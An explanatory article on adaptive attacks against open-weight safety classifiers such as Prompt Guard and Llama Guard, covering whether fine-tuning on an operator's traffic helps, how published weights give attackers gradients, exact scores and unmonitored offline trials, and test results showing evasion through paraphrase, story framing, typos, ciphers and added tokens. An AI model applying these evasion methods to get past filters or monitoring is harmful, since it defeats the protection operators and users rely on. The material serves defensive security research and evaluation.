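# Adaptive attacks on open-weight safety classifiers and the effect of fine-tuning on one's own traffic

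## Safety classifiers and the advice to fine-tune them

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a language model's inputs or outputs and scores them as acceptable or not. It is separate from the language model it protects, and often much smaller. When the classifier flags a dangerous request, the surrounding software can block it. The language model may also decline such requests itself because its developer trained it to.

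Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral have all published the weights of safety classifiers, which are the numbers set during training that determine a model's output for any input. A classifier is public if its weights are published, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. This lets operators, the people who build applications on language models, adjust their protection, but it also lets attackers practise on an exact copy. Developers often advise operators to fine-tune a public classifier, meaning to train it further on examples from their own application. The advice was originally meant to reduce mistakes on ordinary inputs, but some readers have since taken it to make the separate claim that fine-tuning also protects against attackers.

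### Where a classifier sits

An operator can use a classifier to check the user's prompt before it reaches the language model, the response before the user sees it, and documents that the application retrieves. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning agent that reads review sites, one of which contains hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to an attacker. Meta's classifier Prompt Guard 2 scans each page as it arrives, and if it flags one, the software drops the page before the agent can act on it.

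A prompt injection is text planted in outside material to make a model follow a stranger's orders. A jailbreak is an instruction, typically from the user, designed to override a model's built-in safety features. The distinction affects what a classifier should flag. A request for a poem is harmless when a user types it, but *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta paper on security testing, gives it as an example of a command that can count as an injection when it appears in a tool's output. Meta therefore gave the first Prompt Guard separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. In the model card for *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the documentation that accompanies its weights, Meta suggests filtering user dialogue on the jailbreak label alone and third-party data on both labels.

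### Two designs

Prompt Guard is an encoder, a small model that takes in a whole passage and returns numbers instead of text. Meta built the first version from mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder published by Microsoft. It has 86 million parameters in its main body, few enough to run or fine-tune without specialised hardware, and handles up to 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so operators have to cut longer documents into pieces. For each piece the model computes one raw number per label and converts the three into probabilities that add up to 1. If z1, z2 and z3 are the raw numbers for benign, injection and jailbreak, the probability of a jailbreak is

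exp(z3) / [exp(z1) + exp(z2) + exp(z3)].

Meta's sample code uses this probability as the score for a user's message. For third-party text it adds the injection and jailbreak probabilities together.

The other design turns a general-purpose language model into a classifier. The model receives a prompt or a response along with instructions and generates a verdict. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page, Llama Guard 4 outputs text stating whether the content is safe and, if not, which categories it violates. *Opir* (2026) reports that this design dominates the current generation of classifiers.

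A written verdict usually has an underlying score. *DARWIN* (2026), which compares several of these models, lists the rules for turning their outputs into decisions. The software looks for "safe" or "unsafe" in the output of Llama Guard 3, and for a yes or a no in that of IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1. For Google's ShieldGemma, it compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two gives a score between 0 and 1, much like an encoder's. Anyone with the weights can compute this score, even if the application shows only the verdict.

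*BELLS-O* (2026) tests both designs in the same evaluation, and *TRACE* (2026) lists the base models and sizes of the language-model classifiers. Together, the two papers cover most of the open-weight families in use in 2026.

| Family | Developer | Parameters | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | 22M, 86M | benign or malicious, with a score |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12B | safe or unsafe, with categories |
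| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B | yes or no, from probabilities |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8B | yes or no |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | 8B | safe or unsafe |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | safe, controversial or unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B | a reasoned verdict under a written policy |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3B | yes or no, converted to a score |

*UniGuard* (2026) counts Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 among the widely used safety classifiers. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) built Qwen3Guard to judge both prompts and responses, whereas Prompt Guard 2 screens only prompt text, according to mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*.

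Two of the newer families let an operator adapt the classifier without any training. Shieldstral takes a plain-language question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the software computes a score from the model's probabilities for yes and no. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, it was designed this way because content that suits a cybersecurity tool could do harm on a mental health platform. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a written policy, and *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that this approach works especially well where developers have too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk. Changing the question or the policy doesn't change the published weights, so an attacker still has the same model as the operator and lacks only the operator's wording.

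### Scores, thresholds and attacks

A classifier gives each input a score, which is higher for riskier content. On Meta's model card, a request for a poem scores about 0.00001 and an order to ignore earlier instructions scores about 0.9999. The software flags inputs that score above a threshold, so at a threshold of 0.9, a message that scores 0.85 goes through.

Suppose a bank runs a support chatbot and tests a classifier on 1,000 acceptable messages and 100 unacceptable ones. If the classifier flags 20 of the acceptable messages, its false positive rate is 2%. If it flags 80 of the unacceptable ones, its recall is 80%. If all the unacceptable messages use a specified attack, the evasion rate under that attack is 20%, the share the classifier fails to flag.

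Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of flags, so the false positive rate and recall tend to fall together. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate. Chennabasappa and colleagues report recall at a 1% false positive rate, meaning they set the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of benign prompts and then measure the share of attacks it catches. Operators of language-model classifiers face the same choice in a less visible form. With Qwen3Guard, they must decide whether to treat the middle label, "controversial", as safe or unsafe. *PGuard* (2026) treats it as unsafe in its evaluation, which is the stricter setting.

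Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights. The bank's own traffic is the requests, documents and responses that pass through its application. The bank might fine-tune its classifier on several thousand support messages from this traffic, with "kill the pending transfer" labelled as acceptable. It keeps the weights of the resulting fine-tuned copy private.

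*RAISED* (2026) defines a static attack as one whose content the attacker chooses independently of the defended model, such as replaying a published list of jailbreaks against the bank's chatbot. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence, for instance by repeatedly rewording a request and keeping each change that lowers its score. Its success depends partly on the attacker's access. An attacker with query access can submit inputs and see only the decision or the score. One with white-box access has the weights and can also calculate the gradients, which indicate how the score responds to small changes in the input. A transfer attack is built on one model and used against another, so anyone who practises on a public classifier before approaching the bank's fine-tuned copy is attempting one.

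Good results against static attacks are weak evidence that a defence will withstand adaptive ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, notes that several common defences were evaluated by their designers on fixed sets of hand-written injections, and warns that skilled adversaries can overcome such defences by adapting. Adaptive tests can also mislead. In the *RAISED* experiments, an automated attack got no signal to learn from on most of the defences. The paper does not count this as robustness, because the attack's failure does not show that no successful attack exists.

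### Where the advice comes from

Meta has recommended fine-tuning Prompt Guard since its first release in July 2024. In the model card, it advises developers to fine-tune the model "on their application-specific data and use cases" for optimal results and to add other protections around it. Meta also lists two limitations in the card.

Meta listed two limitations of Prompt Guard. The first is that the model "is not immune to adaptive attacks", because it is open and attackers may use known methods to construct inputs that mislead it. The second is that a single model may not capture all the variation across applications, which see different mixtures of benign and malicious prompts and can differ on whether the same input is harmless or hostile. Meta mentioned fine-tuning only under the second limitation, where it wrote that fine-tuning in practice "yields optimal results".

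Meta makes a more modest claim in the card about adaptive attacks. It argues that the classifier is still typically worth deploying because less motivated attackers fall back on familiar techniques, and because an attacker now has to get the same input past both the classifier and the language model. Neither argument depends on fine-tuning.

The model card reports that Prompt Guard did almost perfectly on test data drawn from the same datasets as its training data and less well on unfamiliar material. Meta took the near-perfect result as a sign of what fine-tuning to a specific distribution of prompts could achieve. That inference is reasonable for ordinary performance, but the test sets were fixed collections, and Meta reported no trial in which anyone optimised inputs against a fine-tuned version. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, dated August 2024, reprints the limitations in nearly the same words but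 makes the recommendation more softly, saying "we also highlight the option of fine-tuning".

Prompt Guard 2 followed in April 2025 with a narrower aim. Meta had found the injection label too broad to be useful, so it dropped the label and trained the new models to recognise explicit attempts to override instructions. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that the broader aim had led to excessive false positives when the classifier lacked context about the user's intent or the application's goals. For subtler attacks, they recommend a second tool that audits an agent's reasoning.

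The card for the new version, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, still lists the two limitations separately. Meta warns that adversaries "may develop sophisticated attacks specifically to bypass detection", but no longer mentions the open release as a reason. In the entry on application-specific prompts, Meta notes that fine-tuning improves performance. Elsewhere on the card, it says more specifically that fine-tuning on domain-specific prompts "improves accuracy and reduces false positives", for example where inputs deal with specialised topics or follow a particular tool-use format. The card also describes a defence against tampering with the text, but this is a modified tokenizer that Meta built into the published model.

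So neither card credits fine-tuning with stopping adaptive attacks, though other sources could give readers that impression. Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends fine-tuning "for optimal results" but omits the limitations, so a reader who starts there can't tell which problem the advice addresses. LLM Reference's *Prompt Guard Models by AI at Meta*, an entry in a catalogue of AI models, suggests that the classifier may need fine-tuning on application data to "improve its resilience against adaptive attacks". This presents the remedy for one limitation as a remedy for the other.

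### The further claim

Fine-tuning a public classifier on an operator's own traffic may still make it harder to evade for an attacker who has the public weights and adapts to the defence. Meta neither makes nor denies this claim, and it deserves its own test. Fine-tuning could have this effect in three ways.

The simplest reason fine-tuning might help is that it changes the weights. The attacker has only the public classifier, so an input optimised against it may fail on the operator's fine-tuned copy. The amount of protection depends on how much fine-tuning changes the classifier's decisions on the attacker's inputs. A copy can become much better at handling a bank's vocabulary while still treating most attacks as it did before.

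Fine-tuning might also let the operator lower the threshold without getting more false positives. Suppose the public classifier scores 1% of a bank's ordinary messages above 0.8. If the bank can tolerate only that many false positives, it has to set its threshold at 0.8, and an attack that lowers its score to 0.6 gets through. If only 1% of ordinary messages score above 0.4 after fine-tuning, the bank can lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch the same attack, provided that fine-tuning has not lowered the attack's score too. The July 2024 card suggests a quicker fix for false positives, raising the threshold of the unmodified model, but this makes evasion easier because an attacker doesn't have to lower the score as much.

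The remaining option is adversarial training, which uses inputs built to fool the current version of a model so that the next version learns to flag them. Meta did something close to this when it trained Prompt Guard partly on data from red-teaming, or deliberate attacks on earlier versions. An operator's own traffic will contain such inputs only if somebody has already aimed them at the application, and the operator then has to find them. Meta suggests using the classifier to pick out suspicious inputs for labelling, but an input that has fooled the classifier has a low score and will rank near the bottom. Even if the operator finds the right examples, they may not cover new attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* cautions that training a language model on hand-written attacks that worked before may not help it with unseen ones, and a classifier could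 well have the same weakness.

Another drawback of fine-tuning on one's own traffic is that attackers write some of it. They can plant examples that make the retrained classifier err in ways they choose, which is known as poisoning. A bank that fine-tunes on unfiltered traffic could end up with a classifier that is easier to evade than the original.

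## What published weights give an attacker

White-box access gives an attacker exact scores, gradients, unlimited private trials and knowledge of the tokenizer and base model, none of which a visitor to the bank's chatbot has. How much this helps depends on what the attacker has to achieve, which includes more than a low score from the classifier.

### The attacker's objective

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes evasion as a search under constraints. The attacker starts with an input that a model classifies correctly and looks for a similar one that the model misclassifies. In image recognition, "similar" often means that no pixel changes by more than a set amount. In malware detection, the size of the change may not matter, because the altered program only has to escape detection and still do its damage.

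Evading a safety classifier is closer to the malware case. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for an input x, and let t be the threshold. The attacker begins with an unacceptable input x that scores above t and looks for a rewritten version x′ such that

s(x′) ≤ t,

on the conditions that x′ keeps the meaning of x and still works on the protected language model. Without these conditions the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the request with a harmless one.

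The attacker's input must still work on the language model, which makes the task much harder because the classifier's weights contain no information about how that model will respond. An edit that disguises a request from the classifier may make it unintelligible to the language model or trigger that model's own refusal. Getting past the language model can also make the classifier harder to evade. Meta reports that complex prompts that get past a language model's safety training tend to be easier for Prompt Guard to detect.

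Suppose an attacker writes 100 versions of a request, and 30 score below the classifier's threshold while 20 still work on the language model. If the two properties are unrelated, about 6 versions have both, and if they conflict, fewer do. The classifier's weights let the attacker find the 30 in private. Finding which of those also work requires access to the language model, either through the application or, if its weights are public too, by running a copy. When the classifier checks responses, the attacker has even less control, because the language model writes the text that the classifier scores.

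*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) breaks such constraints down further for attacks that must produce a real object, not just a list of numbers. The attacker can use only the transformations available for that kind of object, and the result must preserve the object's function, look plausible to a human analyst and survive any automatic clean-up before it reaches the model. All four constraints apply to text. For example, a moderator may find a hidden instruction on a review site odd and delete it, whatever score the classifier gives it.

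### Exact scores

Meta's sample code for the first Prompt Guard returns a score with 16 decimal places. An application usually shows the user only whether a message went through, so an attacker can't see most of their progress.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a rewrite lowers an input's score from 0.9999 to 0.99. The application blocks both versions, so a visitor can't tell that the score fell. An attacker with the weights can see the small drop in the score and the larger change in the raw numbers behind it. A two-label classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 computes its probability p from the difference between two raw numbers, and that difference equals ln(p / (1 − p)). It is about 9.2 at a score of 0.9999, 4.6 at 0.99 and 2.2 at 0.9, so the rewrite has covered about two-thirds of the distance to the threshold.

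The published weights don't include the operator's threshold, so an attacker can aim for a score well below any threshold the operator is likely to use.

### Gradients and a linear example

An attacker can use a gradient to estimate which changes to an input are likely to help before trying them, whereas a score only shows whether a change helped once it has been made. One gradient calculation covers the whole input. Without gradients, an attacker has to alter the words in a 300-word message one at a time and score each version to find out which matter most.

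The simplest classifier to analyse is a linear one, which multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 4, and an input's raw score is 10 above the threshold. An attacker who changes only the first feature must lower it by 10/3, or about 3.3, and one who changes only the second must lower it by 10/4, or 2.5. The shortest change that evades the classifier lowers both features in proportion to their weights, which for a linear classifier are also the gradient. The weight vector (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so this change has length 10/5 = 2. It lowers the first feature by 1.2 and the second by 1.6, which reduces the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10.

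With two features, guessing a direction isn't much of a handicap. If the input has 100 features, with the weight vector's length still 5 and the gap still 10, the best change still has length 2. For a random direction, the cosine of its angle with the best direction gives the fraction of each step that lies along the best direction. In n dimensions the average absolute cosine is about √(2 / (πn)), which is 0.08 for n = 100. A direction with that cosine needs a change of about 2/0.08 = 25, over 12 times the minimum, and half of all random directions raise the score. The required change grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so with 10,000 features it is about 250.

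An attacker without gradients can use exact scores instead, but this takes more queries. If the attacker can set the features of this linear classifier freely, working out the whole gradient takes 101 scores: one for the original input and one after changing each of the 100 features in turn. A real classifier isn't linear, so its gradient differs from one input to the next and the attacker would have to keep repeating the process.

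Text adds a further difficulty because it is discrete. A classifier converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient describes how the score would respond to a slight change in those numbers, but most such changes don't correspond to any token. In the two-feature example, if the features could change only by whole numbers, the ideal change of 1.2 and 1.6 would be unavailable, and the shortest change that worked would have length √5, or about 2.24. The steps available in text are larger and less regular. When an attacker replaces a word, the score may not change as the gradient predicts over such a large step, and the replacement may also spoil the meaning. Gradients therefore give the attacker a shortlist of promising changes, which the attacker still has to test by running the classifier.

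Some classifiers have no simple gradient for an attacker to follow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and an attacker can't differentiate directly through the choice of each word. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that such steps make hard to compute exactly. Shattered gradients hinder one method of attack, but they don't make the classifier robust. Carlini and colleagues point out that when a defence hides its gradients, an attacker may recover them by other means, and the inputs that fool the model still exist.

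Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) review research on language models in *Can Open Be Too Open?* and report that attacks using the weights are highly effective and can outperform the best attacks without them. They also report that attacks without the weights already succeed at a high rate in many cases. On that evidence, having the weights often makes an already possible attack easier or more reliable.

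### Trials that no operator sees

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can make as many attempts as their computer allows. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model takes 92.4 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre processor, and the smaller one takes 19.3. At those speeds, an attacker testing one input at a time could make about 39,000 attempts an hour on the larger model and 187,000 on the smaller.

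Language-model classifiers are slower, but an attacker can still run them easily. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public classifiers with between 1 and 9 billion parameters on a single A100. One experiment ran five classifiers with seven prompt formats on 1,445 test prompts, or about 50,000 classifications. An attacker could run as many, and no operator would have a record of them.

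Testing attacks on a downloaded copy takes away one of the benefits of running a classifier. Meta recommends Prompt Guard 2 partly as a monitoring tool that helps operators identify bad actors and patterns of misuse. If someone sends the bank's chatbot 200 versions of the same blocked request, the bank can notice the pattern and suspend the account. If the attacker tries them on a downloaded copy and submits only the best one, the bank can't see that pattern.

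Meta asks people for their details before they can download the model, including their full legal name and date of birth for Prompt Guard 2, but the bank has no way to match those details with a visitor to its chatbot. Zingg and colleagues note that nobody can monitor or restrict the use of a model that people run on their own hardware, or withdraw it after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that attackers may use open-weight language models to find flaws in similar closed models, which are harder to search directly because of the provider's controls and monitoring.

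### The tokenizer and the base model

A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a model processes. The classifier and the language model often have different tokenizers, which can split the same message differently. An attacker who has the classifier's tokenizer can see exactly how it will split an input and can test any defence built into it, such as Prompt Guard 2's defence against inserted spaces.

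The base model is the general-purpose model that the developer trained further to make the classifier, and the classifier can inherit its weaknesses. Meta explains that the smaller Prompt Guard 2 comes from a version of DeBERTa with no multilingual pretraining. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, is 0.995 in English but 0.942 across several languages. The larger model's AUCs are 0.998 and 0.995. An operator with customers in several countries needs this information to choose between the two models, and an attacker can use it to decide where to look for gaps.

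Knowing the base model also helps an attacker against a fine-tuned copy, because they can train a stand-in from the same base. Direct evidence of how much all this knowledge helps is limited. Zingg and colleagues cite three earlier studies as giving "some evidence" that access to a language model's guardrails can increase the success rate of attacks.

### What each level of access costs

An attacker with neither white-box nor query access has to choose an attack in advance.

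| Access | What the attacker learns in advance | Main cost to the attacker | What the operator can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Scores, gradients, tokenizer | Computing time | Only the finished input |
| Query, with scores | The score of each trial input | Many requests, with the risk of a ban | Every trial |
| Query, decision only | Whether each trial input passes | Still more requests, with the same risk | Every trial |
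| None | Nothing about this classifier | A high chance of failure | Only the attack itself |

In the linear example with 100 features, an attacker with white-box access reads the best direction from the weights and sends nothing to the operator until the input is ready. An attacker who sees only scores needs about 101 queries. One who sees only decisions has to find the point along each feature where the decision flips. If that takes about ten queries per feature, the total is roughly 1,000. An attacker with no access has to guess a direction.

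If the bank's chatbot turns down a request, an attacker also may not know whether the classifier blocked it or the language model declined it, and so can't tell which one to try to get past. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can test it on its own.

An attacker's level of access can depend on guessing which classifier the operator runs. An operator who runs a public classifier unchanged may not disclose its name, but there are only a few well-known families, and Young's experiment shows that one person can run ten classifiers on the same prompts. An attacker could therefore look for an input that gets past all the likely candidates, so an evaluator learns most by assuming white-box access. As Carlini and colleagues explain, robustness to an attacker who knows everything implies robustness to one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

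### Openness and secrecy

None of this settles whether developers should keep classifiers secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes this principle and restates it as a demand that a system withstand "attackers' unhindered probing", which a downloaded classifier faces.

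Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it creates a false sense of security and tends to weaken designs over time. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that a model may also not stay secret, because an insider could leak it or someone with a device that runs it could recover it from the software.

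Published weights also help defenders directly, by letting them inspect a classifier, measure its errors on their own inputs and retrain it. Outside researchers can compare it with other classifiers, as Young did. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers learned much of what they know about the vulnerabilities of language models by studying open-weight models, then applied it to closed ones.

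*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) argues mathematically that openness can make systems safer. In its model, well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Examining a closed system takes resources, while examining an open one takes none. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from finding a flaw, so they are more willing to spend those resources. With enough hackers, a malicious one is therefore more likely to be the first to find the flaws in a closed system than in an open one. The number doesn't have to be large, because if five hackers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%.

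The argument depends on Park and Park's assumption that a well-meaning hacker who finds a flaw will report it and seek to have it fixed. This makes sense for a software bug. But a report about a classifier may cover only one of a great many evading inputs, and training the model to flag that input may not help it catch the others. Zingg and colleagues stress this difficulty for language models, where lightweight fixes are unreliable and retraining is expensive. They also note that an attacker can keep using the old version to produce harmful content, and conclude that openness currently favours the attacker.

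Their case is weaker for safety classifiers in one respect. An old language model remains useful to a criminal, whereas an old classifier only helps an attacker practise against operators who still run it or something similar. Once an operator replaces the classifier, the attacker no longer has an exact copy of the one in use. Retraining also takes less compute than it does for a language model, at least for a small encoder such as Prompt Guard. Updates are hard to distribute in both cases, because no established system delivers them to models that people have downloaded, and an update may not fit a model that its user has changed. A bank with a fine-tuned copy, for example, would have to repeat its fine-tuning on each new release.

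Fine-tuning also gives the bank weights it can keep secret. Carlini and colleagues propose that a defence can reasonably rely on a secret only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker can't extract information about it through queries. A cryptographic key meets both conditions, but fine-tuned weights don't clearly meet either. Replacing them means another round of training, and a new copy trained on the same data may behave much like the old one. Each response also reveals a little about the classifier's decisions, and in the linear example 101 scores reveal everything. Keeping the weights private takes the bank almost no effort and may slow an attacker down, but the bank should still test its copy as if the attacker had the weights.

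## How often released classifiers are evaded in tests

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested Llama Guard 3 8B on 100 plainly unsafe prompts, and it missed one. It missed 32 after they reworded the prompts in indirect language, and all 100 after they added four tokens chosen using its gradients. Llama Guard 3 8B was the most downloaded safety classifier at the time, so many applications probably shared the weakness.

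An evasion rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attack. Many published evaluations use fixed lists of prompts or simple alterations, and only a few use the classifier's own scores or gradients to search for inputs that evade it.

### Published prompts and new ones

Young ran a static test of ten classifiers, giving each one the same 1,445 prompts once. Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate, with 85.3% of its verdicts correct. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from published collections and 33.8% on the 145 written for the study, the largest gap of the ten. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, with 56.2% on the published prompts and 49.7% on the new ones.

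Part of the gap arises because the two sets contain different shares of acceptable prompts, which count towards accuracy when a classifier lets them through. Acceptable prompts make up more than a third of the published set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts, so a classifier that passes almost everything will score much better on the published set even if it catches no more attacks there.

Estimating recall removes this effect. Qwen3Guard gave the right verdict on 49 of the new prompts. At most 10 of those were acceptable prompts, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 unacceptable ones, or 29% to 36%. The same calculation for other classifiers gives these results:

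| Classifier | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, published | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

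The estimates use Young's totals of 935 unacceptable and 510 acceptable prompts. The paper's breakdown by source doesn't add up to those totals, but the totals do reproduce the accuracies it reports.

The three strongest classifiers did much worse on the new prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but only because the new set contains so few acceptable prompts. It caught about a fifth of the unacceptable prompts in both sets.

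Young suspects that some developers trained their classifiers on the published prompts, but acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports a case where training and test data did overlap. Its small classifier for Russian and English caught 99.9% of a set of Russian prompt injections, but when the researchers audited their training data, they found that it overlapped with at least 27.1% of that set.

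The new prompts also tend to be less direct than the published ones. Most published prompts in the JailbreakBench collection ask outright for something harmful, and the ten classifiers together let through 8% to 24% of them, depending on the category. Many of Young's new prompts put the request in professional language, and those with a corporate setting got through 87% of the time. Young wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and some of the labels are debatable. One printed example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question a bank might want its chatbot to answer.

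Some of the errors in this evaluation occurred because the classifier gave no clear verdict, which isn't evasion in the usual sense. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B correctly flagged 49.9% of the unacceptable prompts, yet Young reports that it let only 12.5% through. For most of the rest, Young's software probably couldn't read the output as a verdict. The model answered the prompt instead of judging it in 11.1% of its responses, and Nemotron Safety Guard did so in 13.6%. An operator can guard against this by blocking any input that doesn't receive a clear verdict, but this produces more false positives.

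Llama Guard 3 8B's recall was about 22% on Young's published prompts, but Bassani and Sanchez measured 99%. The most likely explanation is the choice of prompts. Most of Young's unacceptable prompts are jailbreaks shared online, and Young expected a classifier to refuse all of them. Llama Guard detects categories of harmful content, so it may pass a jailbreak that contains no harmful request. When Bassani and Sanchez put known unsafe requests into 84 jailbreak templates, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% on average.

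### A newer classifier that reads a policy

In *CourtGuard*'s static tests (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 82% accuracy over eight collections, compared with 77% for Llama Guard 4 and 86% for WildGuard. The paper uses gpt-oss-safeguard as a baseline for a competing system. The model's results also depend partly on the written policy it receives, so a different policy could change them.

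One of the collections consists of 50 harmful responses that the researchers obtained with an adaptive attack on a language model. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught 49 of them and Llama Guard 4 caught 48, while ShieldGemma 9B caught none. The attack had adapted to the language model that wrote the responses, and nobody had optimised them to get past gpt-oss-safeguard. This was therefore a static test of gpt-oss-safeguard, and its result isn't evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks.

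The same classifier was right on only 66% of 270 examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and an AI system. A bank's own traffic could resemble those conversations more than it resembles a list of jailbreaks.

### Rewording

Ordinary paraphrasing can get a harmful text past a classifier, without any search for wording that evades it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model reword a set of responses, discarded rewordings that seemed to change the meaning, and scored the rest with six public classifiers from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. Among responses that a classifier had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the responses confidently rated safe had a paraphrase rated unsafe.

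These figures overstate the chance that any single rewording will work, because one flip in a set of paraphrases is enough to count. The researchers also used the same small language model to write the paraphrases and check their meaning, so a few of the flips may reflect real changes in content.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used human annotators for that check. They studied safety judges, classifiers that researchers use to score responses in experiments and that operators can also use as filters. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. New annotators, who didn't see the original labels, agreed with at least 99% of those labels for every style.

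Three of the four judges missed more of the harmful responses in the story versions. The miss rate rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma 9B, from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench project's classifier, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 8B missed slightly fewer but flagged 18% of the harmless responses, up from 12%. Bullet points made every judge slightly more accurate.

Eiras and colleagues also tested three kinds of addition to the responses, all of which left the harmful content in place. They designed the additions to fool the judges but didn't optimise them against any one model. WildGuard missed 1 of the 50 original harmful responses, but it missed all 50 with each of two kinds of addition. The highest miss rate with any of the three was 28% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 90% for ShieldGemma 9B.

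WildGuard had the highest average accuracy of any dedicated classifier in the *CourtGuard* comparison and came second in Young's, so a classifier can rank well on static tests and still fail this way. But the attack requires control over the response, which the language model writes. Eiras and colleagues think an attacker could get some language models to produce the additions, but they didn't test this.

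### Altered text and the safe control set

Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 13 dedicated safety classifiers and a general-purpose Mistral model. They ran the Mistral model under two sets of instructions and counted it as two models, for a total of 15. Their 100 unsafe prompts come from SimpleSafetyTests, a public collection of requests that any classifier ought to flag. They altered the prompts with typos, disguised keywords and ciphers, and wrote indirect versions by hand.

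If an attacker could choose the most effective of five kinds of typo for each prompt, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 20% of the prompts and Llama Guard 2 missed 50%. With the best disguise for the keywords, they missed 32% and 65%. For 12 of the 15 models, all 100 prompts got through in at least one of three ciphers. The four Granite Guardian models seemed far more robust to typos and disguised keywords, missing at most 7% even when the attacker could choose.

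Bassani and Sanchez also ran 100 safe prompts through the same typos, disguises and ciphers. This control set shows whether a classifier still detects harmful content or just flags any odd text.

Under one of the keyword disguises, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged all 100 unsafe prompts but also 99 of the 100 safe ones, so its recall exceeded its false positive rate by only 1 percentage point. Llama Guard 3 8B had a higher evasion rate but was much better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. It flagged 90 unsafe prompts and 21 safe ones, a difference of 69 points.

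Some of Granite Guardian's robustness was real. With each kind of typo, the 3.1 8B model missed at most 4% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 10% to 27% of the safe ones, so it still separated them fairly well. The Granite Guardian models also missed only 3% to 9% of the prompts in indirect language, compared with 21% to 51% for the other models. Strange spelling can't explain that result, because indirect wording contains none. But Bassani and Sanchez had no safe counterparts for these prompts, so the models may flag vague language in general.

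How much the false positives matter depends on the application. Typing errors are more common than deliberately disguised harmless words. If the bank's chatbot received 1,000 acceptable messages a day with misspelled keywords, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B would flag between 100 and 270 of them at its test rates. The real number would probably be lower, because Bassani and Sanchez put a typo in every keyword and most customers don't.

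Oblakov and colleagues tested 15 newer classifiers on Russian prompts, both clean and with eight fixed alterations, and found a similar pattern in one of them. Llama Guard 4 flagged more of both the acceptable and the unacceptable prompts once they were altered. Its miss rate fell from 38% to 16%, and its false positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. Qwen3Guard 8B behaved more as expected, with its miss rate rising from 8% to 15% and its false positive rate only from 3% to 5%. Mistral's Shieldstral missed 13% of the clean unacceptable prompts and 24% of the altered ones.

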